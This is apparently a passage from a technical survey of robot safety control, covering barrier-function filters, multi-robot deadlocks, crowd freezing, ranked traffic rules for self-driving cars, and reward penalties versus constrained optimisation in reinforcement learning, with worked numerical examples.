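To keep the robot from getting stuck, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada add a condition to the program that rotates the goal function V about the goal whenever the robot comes near an edge, so that V's direction of steepest descent never lines up with the direction into the obstacle. In their simulations, the robots that had been stuck on top of the disc then reached the goal. The remedy works only with an elongated goal function, since rotating a round one changes nothing, and the proof assumes a convex obstacle. Han and colleagues also point out that with this additional hard condition, the program may not always have a solution.

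*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) keeps the filter's form but tunes its parameters together with those of the nominal controller. The algorithm simulates the filtered system from many starting points, measures how far from the goal each run ends, and adjusts α, the controller's gains, and the weights the filter uses to compare directions. The nominal controller remains stable at every step of the tuning, so engineers can stop at any time. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, the tuning removed stable traps.

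The ellipse shows how such tuning can help. If the controller corrects sideways errors with a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.4 and the forward gain stays the same, the pull back to the centre line becomes too weak to hold the robot at (−1, 0). The robot slides off in one direction or the other, and only one unstable equilibrium remains. Chen and colleagues note that this is the best result one can expect around an obstacle. Some starting points lead past it on the left and others on the right, so with a controller that varies smoothly, some starting point in between must lead past it on neither side.

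With this change, the robot corrects sideways errors more slowly, even where there is no obstacle. Chen and colleagues' method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and it searches for good settings without proving that no place remains where the robot can get stuck. Engineers can also no longer design the filter before they know the task.

A more direct idea is to make the filter push the robot away from the edge instead of just stopping it there. Han and colleagues explain why this often fails. A wheeled robot that cannot move sideways may stand at an angle where no available motion changes its distance from the obstacle, so no command can push it away. They propose adding a function W of the robot's state that stays between −M and M but must change at a rate of at least η while the robot is close to the edge. Since W can change by at most 2M, the robot can stay near the edge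 for at most 2M/η at a time. If W runs from −1 to 1 and changes by at least 0.1 per second, the limit is 20 seconds. But engineers have to find a suitable W for each system, and the theorem does not rule out a robot repeatedly leaving the edge and returning without making progress.

### Looking further ahead

With all these remedies, the robot still chooses one command at a time. A robot that compares whole courses of action can accept a move that looks bad at first but leads to a better result, such as walking the length of a wall to get round its end. It can also distinguish an obstacle that will stay from one that will move away.

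Kim and colleagues tested this with the same three backup filters that they compared on a simulated highway. The robot, a disc of radius 0.5 m with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, had to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it at 3 m/s, too fast for the robot to outrun, and reappeared at the start after each pass. The robot was safe only in the goal region and in a pocket in the side wall on the way there. Its escape manoeuvre was to drive into the pocket and wait.

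| Filter | Steps on which the nominal controller stayed in charge | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No |

With model predictive shielding and Backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, then came out again, and made no lasting progress. As on the highway, these two filters checked whether the robot could escape almost immediately after each action. Gatekeeper searched up to ten seconds ahead. It let the obstacle pass once, found that the robot could then continue safely, and sent it to the goal.

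These figures again come from only five simulated runs. With the longer search, gatekeeper needed about 11 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 when it checked its candidates in parallel, which was well within the 100 milliseconds available.

The drawback, as before, is that the robot relies on a longer forecast of motion, and few people move as steadily as the simulated obstacle. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search is too short or its time steps are too coarse.

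### Freezing in a crowd

A robot's forecasts of where people will walk can bring it to a halt. Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a hall 6 m wide. The robot assumes that each of them might drift to either side at 0.5 m/s. The strip that each person might occupy starts half a metre wide and grows by a metre every second. After one and a half seconds, the three strips together are as wide as the hall. No path forward is certain to be clear, so the robot stops, although any pedestrian would have walked through one of the gaps.

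Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). They argued that the robot gets stuck because its planner treats pedestrians as moving obstacles, which follow their paths whatever the robot does. People get through dense crowds because others make room for them, but such a planner cannot find a route that exists only if somebody steps aside. Earlier researchers had tried to sharpen the robot's forecasts of where people would walk or to cap the forecasts' growing uncertainty. Even with perfect forecasts, however, the robot might find no gap wide enough for it in a dense crowd.

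Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with likely paths for each person and the robot, then reduces the probability of every combination in which any two of them come too close. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination. They tested the planner on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the real pedestrians or better. A planner with artificially reduced uncertainty but no model of cooperation remained far too cautious. The test was limited because people in a recording cannot react to a robot.

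A planner that relies on people to cooperate can't guarantee safety in the worst case. A pedestrian looking at a phone or unable to see the robot may not step aside. Designers can keep a hard safety filter underneath the planner, but a filter that assumes worst-case behavior from everyone will freeze the robot again.

In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) raise a different objection, which applies to any method that predicts what the neighbours will do before choosing an action. A neighbour's response may depend on the action the robot has not yet chosen. If several robots reason this way, they may disagree about who goes first and all give way at once.

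### Robots that follow the same rule

Grover, Liu and Sycara, in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, analysed the simplest such meeting. Two robots face each other on a straight line, and each has its goal somewhere behind the other. Each robot runs a barrier filter that keeps the distance D between them above a minimum D_s, and the two filters split the responsibility equally. Each robot may approach the other at a speed of at most

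γ(D² − D_s²) / (4D),

where γ plays the role of α. With γ = 1 and a minimum distance of 1 m, this allows each robot 0.375 m/s when they are 2 m apart, about 0.05 m/s at 1.1 m, and nothing at 1 m.

Grover and colleagues proved that two robots get stuck even if they differ, for instance if one drives more aggressively or has further to go. At first both robots drive freely. Then one robot's filter intervenes, and the difference between the robots determines only whose filter intervenes first. Later both filters are active, the distance between the robots shrinks towards D_s, and both come to rest short of their goals. This happens for every combination of controller gains and for all goals that lie beyond the other robot. They also found that three robots in a symmetrical arrangement deadlock.

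Both robots stay on the line because neither the controllers nor the filters produce any sideways velocity. Grover and colleagues conclude that an asymmetrical arrangement can help the robots avoid deadlock, much as a sideways offset frees the point robot from the disc. Other researchers have added small deliberate disturbances to the controllers for the same purpose. But these methods work only where the robots have room to go round each other. In a corridor, or when each robot has to keep to its own path, the robots can change only their speed, so one of them has to go first.

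Zhang and colleagues resolve standoffs between robot arms by giving one arm priority. In their experiments, two arms on opposite sides of a table placed sixteen small blocks into a grid 24 cm wide, so they were constantly in each other's way. When the stall test detects a standoff, priority goes first to an arm that is gripping or releasing a block close to another robot, or that is within 6 cm of its target. Otherwise the software chooses at random, favouring arms that have had priority less often. The chosen arm goes straight to its target while the others abandon their own targets and only keep out of the way. In the experiments, this reduced the probability of getting stuck from as much as 61.2% to zero.

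The negotiation relaxes part of the safety rule, because the favoured arm no longer avoids other robots at all. Preventing a collision then depends on the other robots moving aside in time. The favoured arm still avoids people, whatever its priority. This distinction is sensible because two arms that touch may damage equipment but do not injure anybody. Zhang and colleagues have no proof that the negotiation always succeeds, and they say there might be rare exceptions.

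Fixed roles can prevent the standoff. In another of their experiments, one arm never gave way and the other always did, and no deadlock occurred even though the arms did not communicate. However, if the order of priority is permanent and the robot with priority breaks down before the crossing, the others may wait for it indefinitely.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, avoid this by making the order in which robots cross a preference. Their robots drive along fixed corridors that cross, and one central controller sets their accelerations. It penalises departures from the nominal accelerations and adds a second cost, which contains a number for each robot in a pair. The robot with the larger number tends to accelerate and the other tends to hold back, well before the collision rule has to intervene.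 The order can still change with circumstances. In one simulation, the favoured robot failed 10 m before the crossing and braked hard, and the other robot then went first.

The robots also provably cannot all come to a permanent standstill at the crossing. When every robot is stationary, a change in acceleration has no immediate effect on the barrier function, so the safety condition does not restrict any robot's acceleration, and the yielding cost makes at least one robot start moving.

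The guarantee has several drawbacks. The program can always find a solution only because its barrier condition is slightly soft, and the designers compensate with a wider safety margin. In the simulations, robots with a radius of 1 m used a margin parameter of 4 m, which takes up a lot of space in a warehouse. The central controller needs the state of every robot. If a robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other correctly stops at the edge of the crossing and waits. The proof covers any number of robots, but Rostomyan and colleagues simulated only two.

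Sinhmar and colleagues coordinate robots without a central controller, communication or preset priorities. Each robot keeps to its path and uses its neighbours' measured positions and velocities to estimate whether it or a neighbour will reach each crossing point first. It speeds up a little if it is ahead and slows down a little if it is behind. Its neighbours detect the change and respond in the same way, so a tiny difference in arrival times grows into a clear order. The design deliberately makes the undecided state unstable, like the stuck point on the disc, except that here the instability acts on the robots' speeds rather than their positions.

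In 250 simulated runs of the method with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal and kept the safety distance. Central and distributed barrier filters did worse in the same scenarios. Six small wheeled robots then used the method to cross a room through a common centre. Each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 cm between two trials, but the robot that went first in one trial went last in the other.

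That is harmless when the robots have equal priority but awkward if one carries something urgent, because nobody can tell in advance which robot will have to wait. The guarantee also requires every participant to run the same controller, which excludes pedestrians, and Sinhmar and colleagues leave mixed crowds to future work. It also excludes head-on meetings, where two robots can't pass each other just by changing speed. For the case in Grover and colleagues' theorem, a planner still has to find a different path for at least one of the robots.

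## What should a robot do when it cannot keep every rule?

Most robots have several hard constraints at once, such as a minimum distance from every person, wall and machine nearby. Each constraint may permit many actions even when no action satisfies them all. Suppose a robot is in a dead-end corridor, 0.9 m from the end wall, and a person walks up behind it at 1 m/s without looking. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from both the wall and the person. A barrier filter with α = 1 lets it approach the wall at up to 0.4 m/s. Once the person is also 0.9 m away, the filter requires the robot to move toward the wall at 0.6 m/s or more to stay clear of them, so no speed satisfies both rules.

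The filter's quadratic program then has no solution, so the solver returns an error instead of a command. The motors still need a command within milliseconds. Braking is a common default, but here it would let the person walk into the robot.

A larger α helps only briefly. With α = 2, the robot may approach the wall at 0.8 m/s and only has to move away from the person at 0.2 m/s. A solution exists as long as α times the room left beyond the two margins is at least the person's speed. That room is 0.8 m now, but it will shrink to zero if the person keeps walking, so no value of α works indefinitely. The robot should not have entered the corridor. There may be far fewer states from which a robot can keep two rules forever than states from which it can keep each one separately.

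### Finding the rules that clash

An error message does not show which rules clash. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, derived a test that does. Each rule k has the form bₖ + Gₖu ≥ 0, where u is the command to the motors. The test computes

M = min over λ of max over u of Σ λₖ(bₖ + Gₖu),

where the weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to one. A permitted command exists exactly when M is zero or more.

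In the corridor, the two rules are 0.4 − u ≥ 0 and u − 0.6 ≥ 0. Averaging their left-hand sides with equal weights gives M = −0.1. A stronger motor would not help, because u cancels out. The weights also identify which rules conflict, since a rule with zero weight plays no part in the conflict.

Sah and Keshavan tried this on simulated vehicles crossing a small square, with up to 78 pairs that had to keep their distance from each other. In 52 conflicts, relaxing the rule for the pair that the test had picked out restored a solution 94% of the time, while relaxing it for the closest pair almost never did.

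Some conflicts arise only from the way robots share the work of avoiding each other. If every pair splits its rule equally, a robot with neighbours on all sides is responsible for half of many rules at once, while a robot at the edge of the group has spare capacity. Sah and Keshavan shift the shares towards robots with spare capacity by solving a linear program at each step. Among vehicles of differing strength, this reduced the proportion of control steps with no solution from 51% to 6.2%, and the number of runs in which vehicles came too close fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. A central filter that controlled all the vehicles still had no solution on 5.6% of steps, which suggests that most of the remaining conflicts did not come from the sharing.

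In these cases, the same program finds the command that minimizes the largest shortfall. In the corridor, that command is 0.5 m/s, which misses each requirement by 0.1 m/s. This treats the wall and the person as equally important, though most designers would rather have the robot scrape the wall.

### Lower tasks in the directions left free

Engineers who control robot arms have long ranked tasks. An arm often has more joints than its main task needs, so it can move some of them without disturbing that task. Let v be the joint speeds and w the speed that the main task requires of the hand, with w = Jv for some matrix J. The joint speeds that achieve w are

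v = J⁺w + Nz, with N = I − J⁺J.

J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, gives the smallest joint speeds that produce w. The matrix I is the identity. The vector z contains the joint speeds that suit a lower-priority task. The matrix N projects z onto the *null space* of J, the joint movements that leave the hand's motion unchanged.

One example is a robot whose base slides along a rail and whose telescopic arm extends in the same direction. The hand's speed is the sum of the two joint speeds, so J = (1 1). The main task is to move the hand away from a person at 0.2 m/s, and the smallest solution is 0.1 m/s for each joint. The lower task is to bring the base to its next station at 0.3 m/s. The projection N turns any z = (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ − z₂)/2, (z₂ − z₁)/2), so z = (0.4, 0) adds (0.2, −0.2) to the joint speeds. The base then moves at 0.3 m/s while the arm retracts at 0.1 m/s, and the hand still moves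 away at 0.2 m/s. If the lower task were to pull the hand back towards the person, with z = (−0.2, −0.2), the projection would remove it entirely.

This method handles exact targets but, as *NIPM-HLSP* (2021) explains, it cannot handle inequalities such as joint limits or collision avoidance. For example, a clearance rule requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from people. If an engineer writes this as an exact target of half a metre, the rule uses up a direction of movement even when nobody is near.

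*Hierarchical quadratic programming* removes this restriction by solving one small program per priority level. Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, write the program for a level as

minimise ½‖Au − b‖² + ½ρδ², subject to Cu ≥ d − δ.

The first term covers exact targets, and the inequality covers limits. The slack variable δ is the amount by which the solution violates a limit, and ρ sets the penalty for that violation. As in other level-by-level methods, the result then constrains the levels below.

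If the corridor robot ranks the person rule above the wall rule, the first level requires a speed of at least 0.6 m/s, with no slack. The robot then moves at 0.6 m/s, which requires a slack of 0.2 m/s on the wall rule at the second level. When the person is still 3 m away, neither rule needs slack, and the robot can use a third level to choose the speed that best suits the task.

*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) applies a similar cascade to conflicting safety conditions on a four-legged robot. The robot's behaviour was sensitive to the weights that remained in the program, so the designers added a sampling method to choose them.

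The order of priorities need not put safety first. Luo and colleagues tested a seven-joint arm with a handle of the kind a patient might hold during rehabilitation. Joint limits and collision avoidance were hard constraints, but the limit on the arm's kinetic energy was soft, because a reasonable value depends on the person and how easily they might be injured. The experimenters pushed the arm with a virtual force of up to 25 newtons. When the feel of the handle ranked above the energy limit, the handle behaved exactly as designed and the arm exceeded the limit somewhat. When the order was reversed, the arm kept to the limit and the handle felt different.

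A hierarchy also does not help if the hard rules at its base contradict one another. Luo and colleagues suggest preventing this by guiding the operator, for example through a virtual-reality headset, but this would not work for a passer-by in a corridor.

### Rules that bend at a price

Solving a separate optimization program for every priority level takes time. This is practical for robot arms and humanoids because their programs are simple, but a car's planner has to account for curved roads and moving traffic, and each program may take tens of milliseconds. Many designers therefore put all the slack variables into one program and give large penalty weights to those for the important rules.

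How the price grows with the violation makes a difference, as the corridor shows.

| Method | Speed chosen | Shortfall on the person rule | Shortfall on the wall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst shortfall | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Strict order, person first | 0.6 m/s | 0 | 0.2 m/s |
| Linear prices, 2 to 1 | 0.6 m/s | 0 | 0.2 m/s |
| Squared prices, 100 to 1 | 0.598 m/s | 0.002 m/s | 0.198 m/s |

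A weight ratio of two is enough to reproduce the strict order when penalties are linear, but even a ratio of a hundred is not enough when they are squared, because a tiny violation then adds almost nothing to the total penalty.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, chose squared penalties for breaking rules in a self-driving car because their solver ran more reliably with them. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with weights from 100 million down to 1. It must always obey the limits on acceleration, steering and speed, but it can relax every other rule, even collision avoidance, so its tiers do not form a strict order.

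They tested it in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The car did not meet the collision constraint, which requires a safety distance and not just avoiding contact, on 2.5% of steps, and did not meet the road-edge constraint on 4.9%. Averaged over sixteen safety and traffic rules, the car complied almost exactly as well as the recorded human drivers, but it did worse on some individual rules. For example, its compliance with the rule to stay on the drivable surface was 2.1 percentage points lower.

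The program usually took 28 milliseconds, but without a time limit the slowest case took 5.7 seconds. In 0.58% of attempts, the solver failed or its answer was too inaccurate, and the car braked gently instead. So although a soft constraint guarantees that a solution exists, the computer may not find it in time.

### Ranking the rules of the road

*Minimum-violation planning* assumes that the robot will have to break some rules. The planner measures how badly each possible course of action would break each rule and picks the least bad one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a version for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A *rulebook* is a set of prioritized rules, each of which is a function that gives zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. No outcome counts as infeasible, because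 the car has to choose an option even if all of them are terrible.

Designers therefore have to decide how to measure the severity of a violation, as well as where the limit lies. If a speed rule scores any speeding as 1, slowing down after breaking the limit does not lower the car's score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car speeds and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible.

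Suppose a broken-down truck blocks most of a car's lane, with a solid line on the other side. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, keep 1 m of clearance, not cross the solid line, and reach the destination. No traffic is coming the other way, and the car has three options.

| Option | Collision | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Destination missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
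| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 20 m | 0 |

A strict order compares the rows from left to right. It rejects squeezing past because that breaks the clearance rule, and crossing because that breaks the line rule. The car therefore waits, which breaks only the lowest-ranked rule. The comparison gives the same result an hour later, so the car stays where it is until somebody removes the truck. This deadlock follows entirely from the ranking, not from the car's geometry or controller.

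If the designers swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line because waiting there would break the destination rule. It still waits for a gap if another car is approaching, because avoiding a collision outranks every other rule.

If the destination rule measures delay, the swap will make the car cross a solid line just to save one second behind a truck that is about to move off. Censi and colleagues avoid this in a similar example by splitting the rule in two. They rank a rule against choosing a path that ends at an obstacle above lane keeping and clearance, and a preference for short paths below them. In their planning tests, they then swapped lane keeping and clearance. The car crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in its lane and passed close by when lane keeping ranked higher.

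Designers can also rewrite the rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* uses a formal language for conditions that hold over time, such as "eventually return to the lane". In its example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and has five possible paths. Of the collision-free paths, the one that makes the most progress never returns to the lane. The planner instead chooses a path that gets almost as far and does return.

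A planner of this kind has to compare thousands of candidate paths quickly, and most solvers can minimise only a single number. If violations can be arbitrarily small, no fixed set of weights reproduces a strict order exactly, because a small enough violation of a high rule always adds less to the weighted total than some gain on a lower rule takes away. The planner with the return-to-lane rule avoids this problem by rounding each violation to one of a few levels. With ten levels, four rules fit into one four-digit number, with the highest rule first. Waiting behind the truck might then score 0009, crossing the line 0020 and squeezing past 0600. The planner does the same with binary digits. The drawback is that it ignores differences smaller than one level.

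Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that the level-by-level method, which handles the top rule without regard to the others, may settle on a solution that a later level cannot improve, such as passing an obstacle on the wrong side. They instead keep all the rules in one weighted sum and reduce the weights of the lower-priority rules towards zero as the solver runs. This worked better than the level-by-level method in a driving test. Their proof covers only the top rule, and it guarantees only a solution that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best overall.

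All these comparisons assume that the outcome of each option is known in advance. If crossing the line carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, the designers must also decide whether any risk counts as a violation of the top rule.

### Who sets the order

In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, the order of the rules determines which vehicle a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop and cannot avoid a collision. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane, where the impact is harder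 but the other vehicle is at fault for driving on the wrong side.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability. They want these regulations to follow an informed public debate and to leave the details to manufacturers. Their production code contained about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

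Published priority orders differ. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about traffic rules, ranks pedestrians' lives first, followed by emergency vehicles, officials directing traffic, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way, defensive driving and emergency exceptions. The solid line next to the truck is a road marking, so it would come sixth. Reaching the destination is not on the list, so under this ranking it is no reason to cross the line.

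The law is more flexible than any of these lists. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points to the doctrine of necessity, a defence that can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent greater harm. Some researchers encode this as layers of exceptions to basic traffic rules. Others place ethical rules above legal ones, so every conflict between the two automatically produces an exception.

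Manufacturers already make such choices in cars on the road. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. The paper contrasts this with a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would object to the Waymo's swerve. The Tesla put passenger comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road, and a regulator would probably not have approved that ranking in advance.

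### Orders that change with the situation

An ambulance on an emergency call may drive against the flow of traffic, and a car with weak brakes should keep a greater distance than usual. No single order of priorities covers both cases. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the order depend on the *context*, such as the kind of area the robot is in. They give each context its own strict order of objectives, and rank the contexts for places where two of them apply.

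Their algorithm first works out a complete plan for each context, as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines the plans by using each one where its context applies. The combination can fail even if every plan is good. Suppose the order near the truck puts clearance first, so the car backs away, and the order further back puts progress first, so the car drives forwards again and shuttles between the two places forever.

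The algorithm therefore checks whether the robot can still reach its goal from every state. If not, it first recomputes only the plans for the less important contexts, and changes those for more important contexts only if that is not enough. If a plan without such cycles exists, the algorithm finds one. In three simulated settings (an underwater robot, a warehouse and a taxi), the combined plans reached the goal in 83% to 95% of runs without this repair and in all runs with it. A small wheeled robot in a mock warehouse also failed to reach its goal without the repair.

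These results depend on the robot recognising the context correctly. When Rustagi and colleagues had the software infer the contexts from ten demonstrations, the taxi reached its goal in only 63% of runs, while the other two robots reached theirs in over 96%. A real vehicle that made the same kind of mistake could apply the motorway order on a residential street.

The order of priorities can also be wrong. Rustagi and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that puts travel time above pedestrian safety on motorways, because motorways typically have no pedestrians. In a construction zone, the car puts avoiding uneven surfaces above pedestrian safety. Both orders become unsafe when somebody gets out of a broken-down car or a road worker steps into the lane. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing contexts and orders raises ethical questions that their method does not answer.

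A fixed order avoids both kinds of mistake. Other road users and regulators can predict what the car will put first, and engineers can test one order much more thoroughly than a dozen. It also makes accidents easier to investigate. In every cycle, Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller records how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can compare the record with the intended priorities. If the priorities had changed during the drive, the engineer would also have to find out which ones applied at the time of the accident and whether the car had chosen them correctly.

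The objection to a fixed order is that designers cannot foresee every situation, and in those they miss, obeying the order leads the car to a bad result, as it does behind the truck. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, too many for designers to compare even for one situation. The researchers therefore sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups instead.

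Chang and colleagues also measured how much context matters. They used a public collection of 92 traffic scenes in which people had judged which of two possible paths was better. One fixed order of the rule groups agreed with these judgements about 81% of the time. When they chose the best order for each scene separately, always keeping the group of rules that directly affect people's safety on top, agreement rose to 85–86%. They appear to have chosen these orders using the same judgements they scored them against, so a car that had to choose its order in advance would probably gain less. A typical individual judge agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, which leaves little room for any order to do better.

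The gain might be larger in situations like the one with the truck, because the test left out the rules about progress and comfort. Still, the test supports a compromise in which the rules that protect people rank highest everywhere and only the order of the other rules changes. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) restricts the changes further by activating its rulebook only when the software detects a situation that might justify an exception.

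Even this compromise leaves some cases that no reordering can settle. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenes, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to regain clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had approached it. Moving predictability above clearance gave the preferred answer in that scene, but Chang and colleagues suggest that people's preference depended on who had caused the close approach, which none of the 19 rules covered.

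## Can a reward function say that safety comes first?

The planners in the previous section compare options whose outcomes they can calculate. A robot that learns by trial and error cannot do this at first, so it has to learn what matters from its reward. Engineers usually include safety by subtracting a penalty whenever the robot hits something. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a typical reward for a simulated robot arm that reaches past pillars. The arm gains points as its hand gets closer to the goal. It loses points for every time step, for passing over the pillars, and for every step its hand spends inside one.

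Such a penalty is a soft constraint. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy hall, take a detour, or stand still.

| Option | Average reward per trip | Collision risk per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 2% |
| Detour | 8 | 0.5% |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for each collision is p points, the shortcut earns 10 − 0.02p on average and the detour 8 − 0.005p. The policy with the highest average reward therefore takes the shortcut if the penalty is below about 133, takes the detour if it is between 133 and 1,600, and stands still if it is above 1,600, because even the detour then loses points on average. With a penalty of 200, one collision cancels the reward for 25 deliveries by the detour. That may be a sensible trade-off, but if the reward for the shortcut rose from 10 points to 12, the robot would go back to taking it.

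The range also depends on the risks. If the detour gets busier and its collision risk rises to 1.5%, the robot takes it only when the penalty is between 400 and 533, and with the penalty of 200 it now takes the shortcut. The usable weights can also vary between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest weight that preserved at least three quarters of the task reward was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

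A small penalty can still prevent many collisions. In *The One RING* (2024), which trained one navigation policy for many robot bodies, a collision penalty of 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of trips without any collision from 47% to 61%.

### Learning to collide and learning to do nothing

A badly chosen penalty can teach a robot to risk collisions. *OptLayer* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to reach a target near an obstacle. A collision ended the *episode*, a single attempt at the task. With a collision penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Its best strategy was to rush to the target for the reward and possibly hit the obstacle, which started a new episode. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but made the arm explore less.

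*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports a similar problem with simulated robots that meet in narrow hallways. A robot that backs up to let another pass loses points at every step, so it may learn to crash in order to stop losing points. The designers prevented this by giving each robot at least 0.01 points for every step it survived.

High penalties tend to make a robot avoid the task. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated arm had to press a button. With a much higher collision penalty, arms trained by a standard method avoided the button altogether and earned almost no reward.

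This can happen even when the best policy under the reward would do the task. Suppose the delivery robot collides on 10% of its detours early in training. With a penalty of 200, a detour is worth −12 points on average, although a trained robot would average 7. The robot may learn to stand still before it becomes skilful enough to gain points from detours. *Trajectory First* avoids this by searching for whole movements that press the button and then training the policy from those examples. Under the same high penalty, all the resulting policies pressed the button.

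Penalties for things other than collisions can also keep a robot from moving. In *Imagined Potential Games*, robots stayed put when the reward for approaching the goal was smaller than the penalty for the energy needed. The walking robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its main reward at the end of an episode. It also received small penalties, which were larger while it walked, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

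### A strict order and a tolerated risk

With a lexicographic order, the robot compares collision risks first and looks at rewards only if the risks are equal. It therefore stands still in the three-route example, and would do so even if the detour earned a million points and caused only one collision in a billion trips, because no reward can make up for a higher risk. A strict order is useful only if the robot can do its job at the lowest achievable risk. For example, if there were also a slow route with no risk that earned 1 point, the robot would take it.

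A penalty above 1,600 has the same effect here, but it would have to exceed 8 billion if the detour's risk fell to one in a billion.

The engineers can instead tolerate a collision risk of up to 1% on any route and have the robot choose among the remaining routes by reward. This excludes the shortcut, and the robot takes the detour. Any limit from 0.5% to just below 2% has the same result. Rescaling the rewards does not change this range, whereas doubling them all would double the range of suitable penalties.

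Tolerating some risk has its own drawbacks. The robot ignores differences in risk below the limit, so it would prefer a route with a 0.9% risk and a reward of 8.1 to the detour. Somebody also has to measure the risk, and a short trial could easily make a robot that always takes the shortcut look safe enough, since it has about a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision. Real limits on injuries are far lower than 1%, and checking them takes many more trips.

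### A budget for the average trip

Researchers often express a tolerated risk as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a robot that moves from state to state and collects rewards. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. The task is to

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

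Always taking the detour uses only half of a 1% risk budget, so the robot can raise its average reward by sometimes taking the shortcut. If it takes the shortcut on a fraction x of its trips, its average risk is 0.02x + 0.005(1 − x), which reaches 1% when x is one third. The best policy therefore chooses at random, taking the shortcut on a third of trips and the detour on the rest, for an average reward of 8.67.

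The robot meets its budget exactly, but people in the hall still face a 2% risk whenever it takes the shortcut. The budget limits the average risk over all trips, so it is not a hard constraint on individual actions. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which satisfies a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

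The most common training method turns the budget back into a penalty, but adjusts the penalty automatically. It maximises

expected reward − λ(expected cost − d),

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the software raises λ if the robot exceeded the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the robot stayed under it.

For the three routes, suppose λ starts at zero and changes each round by 1,000 times the difference between the measured risk and the 1% budget. The robot first takes the shortcut, which raises λ by 10 per round. After 14 rounds, λ is 140 and the detour becomes the better choice. The detour uses less than the budget, so λ falls to 135 and then to 130, and the robot returns to the shortcut. It then takes the shortcut in one round out of three. The average risk over these rounds equals the budget, but no single round produces the right policy.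 When engineers stop training, they get a robot that either always takes the detour or always takes the shortcut, which has twice the permitted risk.

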